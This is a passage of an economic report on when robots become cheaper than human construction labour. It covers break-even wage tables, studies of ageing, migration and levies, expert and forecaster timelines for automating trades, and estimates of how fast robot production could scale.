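| Worker | Cost per hour | Robot's cost for the same work | Highest system price that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, construction average | $51 | $56 | $85,000 |
| United States, labourer | $33 | $46.50 | $55,000 |
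| Japan, building worker on public projects | $31 | $45.50 | $52,000 |
| Singapore, migrant worker (illustration) | $10 | $35 | $17,000 |
| Rural India, building worker | $0.60 | $30 | $1,000 |

Set-up would cost less in India than in America because Indian engineers earn less, but $1,000 would not buy even the cheapest humanoid. The base-case robot is also far too expensive in Singapore. Seng Soon Huat's painting robots can pay off there because each does the work of two people, while the base-case robot does half the work of one.

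Exchange rates matter too, since makers sell robots on a world market while wages are local. The Japanese daily rate fell from 19,121 yen in the late 1990s to about 13,000 in 2012 as construction spending shrank, and has risen every year since, nearly doubling. But the yen has weakened since 2012, when a dollar bought about 80 yen, so the hourly wage is still around $20. For a Japanese contractor, 14 years of rising pay have therefore done little to make a robot priced in dollars cheaper relative to labour, though they have done more for a Japanese-made robot.

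### Ageing workforces and factory robots

Economists have measured how scarce labour affects the use of robots, but almost entirely in factories. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) compared the growth in industrial robots in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014 with the ageing of their populations. They measured ageing as the change in the ratio of people aged 56 or over to people aged 21 to 55, who do most manual production work. They included the change expected up to 2025, because a robot lasts about 12 years and its buyer has to plan ahead.

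Ageing explained about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. Where the ratio of older to younger people rose by 10 percentage points more, firms installed 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers. The average increase was about three robots per thousand. By this estimate, the gap in robot adoption between the United States and Germany would have been half as large if the American population had aged as fast as Germany's.

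The link could also run the other way, if automation affects the age of a country's workforce by changing who migrates there. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted ageing from birth rates between 1950 and 1985, which later robots can't have affected, and got a very similar result. Ageing also had no effect on purchases of manual machine tools or computers, which suggests that firms were specifically replacing production workers. These checks support Acemoglu's statement to MIT News that there was "a lot of evidence" that ageing causes automation.

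The study measures ageing, not pay, so it can't be used to estimate how many robots a given wage rise would bring. It found that ageing had more effect in industries where more of the work could be automated. Construction needs younger workers as much as factories do, but far less of its work suits robots. That would explain why Japan, whose population is among the world's oldest, still builds mostly by hand after its contractors have tried for decades to automate.

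### Cheaper robots in Japan

Japan isn't among the 60 countries because the definition used in its robot statistics changed, but *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) studies it separately, using records of robot sales from 1978 to 2017. The paper compares industries whose robots became cheaper quickly with industries whose robots did not, which is possible because industries buy different kinds of robot. In 1982, welding robots made up 46% of robot spending by makers of cars and other vehicles but only 3% of robot spending by makers of electrical machinery, and welding robots then became cheaper much faster than assembly robots.

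A 1% fall in robot prices increased the number of robots by 1.54% and employment by 0.44%. If the same relationship held for large changes, halving the price would nearly triple the number of robots and raise employment by about a third. Employment rose because cheaper production let manufacturers sell more, which created more jobs than the robots replaced.

Heavy demand for robots could have affected their prices, but the results held up when Adachi and colleagues used export prices instead, and when they left out the largest buyers, the car and electrical industries. Still, the study covers only 13 broad industries, 12 of them in manufacturing. A second study, *Robotics Technology and Firm-Level Employment Adjustment in Japan*, found that robots destroyed more jobs than they created within manufacturing firms. Both studies could be right if existing firms shrank while new ones grew, but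 the effect on jobs is less certain than the effect on the number of robots.

The price effect also includes the effect of robots becoming able to do new tasks. Adachi and colleagues couldn't observe which tasks were new, so they used falling prices as a stand-in for technical progress in general. A robot that only gets cheaper would probably have a smaller effect, since its price is a small part of the cost of its work.

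Construction is also less likely than manufacturing to gain jobs from cheaper production. A Japanese carmaker that cuts its costs can sell more cars abroad, but builders rarely export houses.

### Does construction lack workers?

The Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), a trade body, surveys contractors every year with a training organisation. In its *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 87% of firms had openings for craft workers, and 88% of those firms said the jobs were at least as hard to fill as a year earlier. Labour shortages had delayed projects at 42% of firms, down from 45% in AGC's *Construction Workforce Shortages Are Leading Cause Of Project Delays* (2025).

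The 88% includes the 38% of firms that reported no change, so it is less alarming than it sounds. AGC also has a stake in the result, because it campaigns for more training money and more legal routes for foreign workers. Slightly more firms had cut their workforce by at least 5% in the past year (37%) than had expanded it by that much (34%).

Economists often argue that an employer who can't find workers at $30 an hour might find them at $40, so a shortage may only mean that the wage is too low. If workers really are scarce, competition for them should push up pay faster than elsewhere. At first sight, this has happened in construction, where hourly pay for production workers rose 4.8% in the year to June 2026, compared with 3.4% across the private sector (AGC, 2026).

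Part of that rise probably comes from a change in the mix of jobs. Residential builders cut 1.5% of their jobs over the same year, while other builders, including those working on data centres, added 2%. If the jobs being added pay more than those being cut, the average wage rises even when no individual worker's pay does. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes an index that holds the mix of jobs constant, and by that measure construction wages rose only 3.1% in the year to March.

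Unemployment among construction workers rose from 3.3% in June 2024 to 4.7%, or 501,000 people, in June 2026, according to figures compiled by AGC (2026). In May 2026, construction had about 330,000 openings and 426,000 unemployed workers.

There is little sign of a general shortage, but some trades seem short of workers. Of the firms trying to hire electricians, 81% found it difficult, the highest share for any craft. Electricians take years to train, so higher pay can't quickly increase their number, and a firm that offers more may only hire them away from another contractor. Half of all firms said that applicants lacked the necessary skills or certificates.

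Electricians and plumbers are among the workers robots are least able to replace. A robot can still relieve a shortage of electricians indirectly by drilling ceilings so that they can spend their time on wiring. The robot may be worth buying even when wages are below break-even, because a contractor who can't hire anyone has to compare its cost with the cost of a delay rather than with a worker's wage. If a delay costs $2,000 a day, the extra few dollars an hour for the base-case robot hardly matter.

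### Migration rules and levies

Migrants do a large share of building work, so migration policy affects its price. In the United States they make up 34% of construction workers and more than 60% of those in plastering, roofing and drywall, according to home builders' figures in *Construction Workforce Crisis Deepens in 2026 Amid Labor Shortages and ICE Raids* (2026). According to Glass Magazine, 35% of the industry's craft workers are foreign-born, about twice the share in the whole economy.

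It is unclear how much recent immigration enforcement has reduced the supply of workers. About 29% of firms in AGC's 2026 survey reported some effect in the previous six months, and 12% said workers had left or stayed away because of actual or rumoured raids. But *How Immigration Enforcement Could Reshape Construction Labor in 2026* reports that Ken Simonson, AGC's chief economist, had earlier said it was hard to find a company that felt even indirectly affected. In May he told Fortune (2026) that closed borders would make hiring much harder, but that a population that stops growing would also need less building. Lower demand would offset some of the pressure on wages.

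Past immigration restrictions encouraged automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe two studies. In one, American farms that lost their temporary Mexican workers, the braceros, bought mechanical harvesters and switched to crops that were easier to mechanise. In the other, metalworking and equipment factories automated more in cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants in the 1980s. In both cases, suitable machines were available. If restrictions raised the cost of American building workers by 10%, from about $51 to $56 an hour, the base-case robot would still be $2 an hour too expensive. Drywall might automate sooner than other trades because it depends most on migrants and already has a finishing robot that costs slightly less than a crew.

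A levy raises the cost of a worker in the same way, except that the government collects the extra money. Seng Soon Huat's painting robots pay for themselves if a painter costs more than S$1,200 to S$2,700 a month, depending on the price of the robot. At S$2,600 a month for a painter, including the S$900 levy, the robots are profitable at all but the highest robot prices. Without the levy the painter would cost S$1,700, and only the cheaper robots would be profitable. Singapore therefore encourages the use of robots through the levy as well as by requiring them in its own tenders.

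### How robots change the wage they compete with

Robots can change the wages that the break-even calculation treats as fixed. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation moves workers out of some tasks and into competition for the rest, which pushes wages down. It also makes production cheaper, which increases demand for workers and pushes wages up. Overall, wages fall when robots are only slightly cheaper than people, but can rise when robots are much cheaper.

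Falling wages could slow adoption just as robots reach break-even. Suppose a worker costs $62 an hour, and at that wage the base-case robot does the same work for $61. Contractors buy robots, the displaced workers look for other building jobs, and the wage falls by 5% to $58.90. The robot's cost also falls, but only to $59.45, so contractors stop buying. They would keep using the robots they already own, because running one costs only about $39 for the same work. A robot that worked at full human speed would cost around $30, so it would stay cheaper than a worker even after a much larger fall in wages.

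Wages can also rise unevenly within a trade. If contractors compete for the few people who can both supervise robots and finish the job by hand, a supervisor's pay might rise to $70 while other workers still cost $62. The robot's cost would then rise to $65, and using it would no longer save money.

The evidence from factories does not settle whether robots will raise or lower wages and employment. Adachi and colleagues found that one more robot per thousand workers raised local employment in Japan by 2.2%, while the same calculation gives a fall of 1.6% for the United States, where robots also lowered pay. One possible reason is that Japan adopted robots very early and made its own, according to a summary of the study from RIETI, a Japanese research institute. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, in which robots never lower wages if a country develops them because its own workforce is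 ageing, but can if they arrive through technical progress abroad.

Construction has too few robots to affect its own wages yet, so robots in other industries may affect them first. Amazon expects its robots to let it avoid hiring more than 160,000 people by 2027, equal to about 2% of the American construction workforce. If some of those people look for work on building sites instead, they will lower labourers' wages and make robots harder to justify, but they won't make electricians easier to find.

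## When might construction and other physical jobs become cheaper to automate?

Few forecasts give a date at which robots will cost less than construction workers. Most are about something easier to define, such as when a robot will be able to wire a house, how many robots factories will make, or how many people will work in construction. Robots could be able to wire houses years before using them is profitable.

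### What AI researchers expect

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Respondents estimated when 39 tasks would become feasible for machines, with about 250 people answering for each task. For installing the electrical wiring in a new home, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that machines could do it within 17 years, by about 2040.

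Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year. The 2040 date is therefore an estimate of when a robot could wire a house at all, regardless of how often it would need help or what the work would cost.

The survey's date for wiring may still be too late. Only three of the 39 tasks got a later date. Respondents put the last of them, solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away. OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than three years after the survey. Automated wiring probably won't arrive that early, because an AI system can try a proof thousands of times with little effort, while a robot electrician needs better hands and recordings of electrical work, which hardly anyone has made.

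The survey also covered all human work. One group estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer was 2047. Another group estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, and the answer was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ by 69 years. They suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. If so, 2047 mostly describes office work. But the wiring estimate is evidence against this explanation, because the same pool of researchers expected that demanding physical job to be feasible before 2047. Alternatively, the people asked about occupations had just considered particular cases, including surgeons and truck drivers, which may have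 made the difficulties more vivid.

Smaller changes in wording also affected the forecasts. People asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task gave a date 17 years away, while people asked for the chance in fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. Forecasts this sensitive to wording can't show whether robots will wire houses in 2035 or 2045.

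Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are even less useful for this purpose. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI by 2050, but the definition of AGI covers only non-physical tasks and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person.

### What forecasters expect of robots and jobs

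In early December 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032. That is about eight years earlier than the AI researchers' date for the wiring alone.

Only 16 people had answered, and people who choose to forecast robotics may be unusually optimistic about it. They had also seen three more years of progress. Like the wiring question, this one concerns ability, so a single house would be enough, even if building it was slow and expensive.

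Metaculus forecasters also raised their estimate of the chance that a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030, from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026, when 112 people had answered. At $20,000, the robot would cost half as much as in the base case, but the cost of a human-equivalent hour would fall only from $55 to $49.

Forecasts of employment are more cautious. In Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, the median forecast is that the number of American construction workers will rise by 2.5% between 2025 and 2030, then fall to 0.7% below the 2025 level by 2035. The forecasters give a 25% chance of a fall of more than 16% by 2035, and a 25% chance of a rise of more than 12%. They expect larger falls among labourers and movers (6.5%) and software developers (10.4%).

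The forecaster Nathan Metzger writes on Metaculus' *Construction Workers* page that there is a good chance robots will be able to do all of these jobs by 2035. He also expects AI to increase demand for buildings, which may be why the median forecast for 2035 is close to zero. The US Labor Department expects employment in the skilled trades to grow 5.3% between 2024 and 2034, and the number of electricians 9.5%, according to Fortune (2026). Neither forecast shows whether the work will become cheaper to automate, because robots could take over drilling and marking while a building boom created more work for electricians.

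### Roboticists and consultants

Brooks, the sceptical founder of Rethink Robotics, gives the most distant dates. In his 2025 essay on dexterity, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades. He expects plenty of robots called humanoids by about 2040, but thinks they will not look much like people.

His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so it competes with humanoid makers for investment. He says investors have asked why it bothers with wheels when humanoids will take over most human jobs within two years. That would be by 2027, but GXO, one of the most experienced users of humanoids, doesn't expect a return on them until about 2028.

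At the other end of the range, Metzger says on Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* page that several companies will almost inevitably be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Another forecaster on the same page, Ľuboš Saloky, thinks today's humanoids are still too slow, expensive and clumsy for production work.

Consultancies mostly forecast sales. Roland Berger bases its figures on modelled costs, expected demand, and how quickly supply chains grew in other industries.

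| Year | Humanoids made that year, baseline | Humanoids made that year, optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 million | 3 million |
| 2035 | 10 million | 30 million |
| 2040 | 30 million | 60 million |
| 2045 | 60 million | 120 million |
| 2050 | 100 million | 200 million |

If production grew in a straight line between these dates, makers would have built about 350 million humanoids by 2045 in the baseline and about 760 million in the optimistic case. RethinkX, the think tank behind the estimate of 25 cents an hour, expects more than a billion in use within two decades and urges governments to spend a substantial part of national income on them. Bain reports much lower forecasts, which put the 2035 market at between $38 billion and over $200 billion. Roland Berger's baseline for that year is $300 billion.

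Roland Berger's demand forecast depends on humanoids costing about $2 an hour to operate. A $25,000 robot would meet that figure if it worked 12,500 hours and needed no upkeep or supervision. Adding one $50-an-hour supervisor for every four robots raises the cost to $14.50 an hour, or $29 per human-equivalent hour if the robots work at half human speed. That would still be cheaper than a building worker, provided a $25,000 robot can do the job.

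The consultancy is less optimistic about the technology than its sales figures suggest. It expects AI models to need another five to ten years to cope with open-ended surroundings, and it treats assembly jobs that last ten minutes or more and vary a great deal as a long-term goal. Most plumbing and wiring fits that description. The firm also advises robot makers, so it benefits from interest in humanoids whichever of its forecasts is right.

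McKinsey, a consulting firm, says that large-scale use of humanoid robots in construction may be a decade away and that people will still oversee them. In McKinsey's *The age of thinking machines*, Zina Cole expects most of the growth in robots that work alongside people to come between 2035 and 2040.

### The case for much faster progress

These dates could all be too late if AI speeds up its own application to physical work. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, and better AI could improve the networks that control robots. Better robots could then build more robots, which would collect more training data and lower the price of the next ones.

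In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe an industrial explosion in three phases. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots and factories make more robots and factories without people. Finally, machines build products atom by atom. They discuss a case for an industrial economy that doubles in size every week until natural resources limit it. Both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

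A simple model shows what a weekly doubling would take. Let X be the robot-hours needed to make one more robot, including its share of the mining, machining and factory building. Let h be the hours each robot works a week. If every robot does nothing but help to make robots, then

doubling time in weeks = 0.69 × X/h

If robots worked nonstop, 168 hours a week, to build more robots, their number would double every week only if each new robot took less than about 240 hours of robot work. Suppose the whole $40,000 price of the base-case robot ultimately pays for labour at $50 an hour. Building one would then take 800 hours of human work, or 1,600 hours of work by robots at half human speed, and the number of robots would double about every seven weeks.

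This is a lower limit, because the price of a robot covers wear on existing factories but not the new ones a growing industry has to build in advance. The robots would also have to do every job in the supply chain, from mining the ore to grinding the gears, because assembly is only a small part of the cost.

The first of Davidson and MacAskill's phases could delay the use of robots on building sites. If an AI system could guide an inexperienced labourer through an electrician's work and check each step by camera, contractors could get skilled work done for closer to a labourer's $33 an hour, and robots would have to compete with that lower wage.

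An industrial explosion also needs money. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation can pay for its own expansion. In their model, workers, owners of ordinary capital such as buildings, and owners of "artificial labour" (AI and robots that do work people used to do) each save part of their income. Automation needs constant investment, and workers' savings provide part of it at first. But automation can also reduce workers' income, which may reduce the savings that help fund it.

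Edhan and Hellman call the point at which this dependence ends "automation breakaway". In words, the condition is

savings from capital income + savings from artificial-labour income ≥ investment needed to continue automating

Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which capital earns 35, artificial labour 5 and workers 60. If the owners of capital and artificial labour save 40% of their income, they save 16. If continued automation costs 20, workers have to supply the other 4. Later, artificial labour earns 18 and workers 45, while capital still earns 35. The owners now save 21.2, enough to pay for automation even if its cost has risen to 21.

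Total income in the second case is only 98. So in this model, automation can become self-financing even while it lowers output, because it moves income to people whose savings fund more automation. It stays self-financing only if each further step raises the owners' savings by at least as much as it raises the investment needed.

The condition is more useful for judging how long an automation boom could last than when one will start. Robot companies don't seem short of money now. Bedrock raised $600 million for its driverless excavators within weeks of their first paid work. But the companies lack robots that can save contractors money. In Edhan and Hellman's model, a job stays with a person as long as at least one of its essential tasks needs a person. This suggests that after a boom there could be far fewer plumbers, for example, while those who remain earn as much as before, or more.

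### What could hold it back

Even if a robot could do most manual work tomorrow, building large numbers of them would take years. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a Western car plant to make robots takes six to ten months.

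Of all the parts in a humanoid robot, precision gears most limit how many can be built. If every suitable gear made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. Other parts, such as cameras and batteries, would hardly limit production. Denain and Rivière also looked at earlier surges in demand, including those for American fighter planes in the Second World War and drones in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as before.

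Denain and Rivière then suppose that a breakthrough in late 2027 makes humanoids able to do most manual work. Makers could clearly produce 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At 1.5 to 3 million a year, it would take three to five years of world output to build enough robots to do half the work of America's roughly 8 million construction workers, if the robots worked one shift at half human speed. Factories and warehouses would compete for the same robots. The calculation assumes that people run the robot factories, and Denain and Rivière expect robots to speed up production only after the first few waves.

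Some testing also takes time that AI can't easily shorten. A maker that wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a robot goes 1,000 hours between serious faults needs about 3,000 hours without one. A hundred robots can do that in 30 hours. But if a cable works loose only after a leg has run for 1,000 hours, finding the fault takes six weeks of continuous running, however many robots the maker has. Finding a pipe joint leak that develops after three years takes three years, unless engineers can age the joint artificially. Roland Berger expects safety standards for humanoids to take at least another two to three years.

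In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. On a building site, checking the position of a drilled hole is easy, but there is no simple test of whether a repair to an old roof was the right one.

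Jobs can also outlast the technology they depend on. One forecaster on Metaculus points out that employment in photo processing took five years, from 2010 to 2015, to fall by half, even though the technology was already more or less obsolete.

### The past two years

Progress in AI since late 2024 supports the first half of the case for acceleration. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Robots also improved faster than some roboticists expected, notably at Holson's household tasks.

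Deployment so far fits the view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan better. GXO is still waiting for a return on its Digit robots, and their maker, Agility, has postponed its next model. Makers shipped more than twice as many humanoids in the first nine months of 2026 as Denain and Rivière estimate for all of 2025, but few went to factories and warehouses. There is no sign yet that robots are greatly speeding up the production of robots.

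Driverless digging is the main exception. Bedrock's excavators went from supervised work to paid work with an empty cab in about a year. The company could move quickly because it converted machines that contractors already used and ran them on sites where it could keep people away. In construction, the slower view has been right about work inside buildings but too pessimistic about large machines outdoors.

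### Conditions for four kinds of work

Conditions are a better guide than a single date, because the four kinds of work below need very different robots. The table gives one combination of speed, supervision and price at which a robot would match a worker who costs $50 an hour. The system lasts five years, and upkeep is 10% of its price a year. The highest price that breaks even is then

P = w × H × (s − 1/n) / 0.3

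where w is the worker's hourly cost, H the hours of use a year, s the relative speed and n the number of robots per supervisor. H is 1,500 hours outdoors and in the skilled trades, and 1,000 for repetitive indoor work and for repairs.

The time between interventions follows from the rule that each supervisor is assigned half the theoretical number of robots. Each intervention takes 10 minutes in repetitive work, 15 minutes in the skilled trades, and an hour in repairs, where someone has to travel to the robot.

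| Work | Relative speed | Time between interventions | Robots per supervisor | Highest system price | How far off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive outdoor work, such as digging | 0.9 | 70 minutes | 4 | $110,000, for a conversion kit | Probably 0–3 years on large sites |
| Repetitive indoor work, such as drilling and painting | 1.2 | 30 minutes | 2 | $115,000 | Already there for some jobs on large floors |
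| Skilled trades in new buildings, such as wiring | 0.5 | 2¼ hours | 5 | $75,000 | Probably the mid-2030s at the earliest |
| Repair of old buildings | 0.5 | 9 hours | 5 | $50,000 | Probably the 2040s |

The dates are rough judgements. In the outdoor row, the price covers only the kit, and the calculation adds $100 an hour for the excavator. Speed matters more in this row than in any other. At 80% of an operator's speed, the kit would have to cost less than about $40,000. Bedrock's machines may already meet these conditions, but nobody has published their speed or how often they need help.

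Indoors, a robot with its own operator would have to work 1.7 times as fast as a person to justify the same $115,000. Hilti's ceiling-drilling robot reached about that speed in Arizona, and Seng Soon Huat says its painting robots are faster. That speed is hardest to reach in small rooms, where moving and setting up the robot take longer than the work.

For the skilled trades, the price is the easiest condition to meet. In the household tests, Physical Intelligence's robots did at most about 13% as much work as a person, so output would have to rise about fourfold. They also failed in about half of their attempts, which lasted only minutes each. A robot electrician would have to work for more than two hours between interventions. If the Metaculus forecasters are right that robots will be able to build a small house by 2032, and making them fast and dependable takes a few more years, the skilled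 trades would become cheaper to automate in the mid-2030s. If the AI researchers are closer to right about wiring, it would happen after 2040.

A repair robot has to work as fast as one doing new construction, but it also has to get to a building it has never seen and manage more than a full working day there without help. If a plumber drives the robot to the house and waits, the robot saves money only if it works faster than the plumber would, however cheap it is. It would be more practical for one person to drop off five robots in the morning and drive between them for the rest of the day, but this works only if each robot gets stuck less than about once a day.
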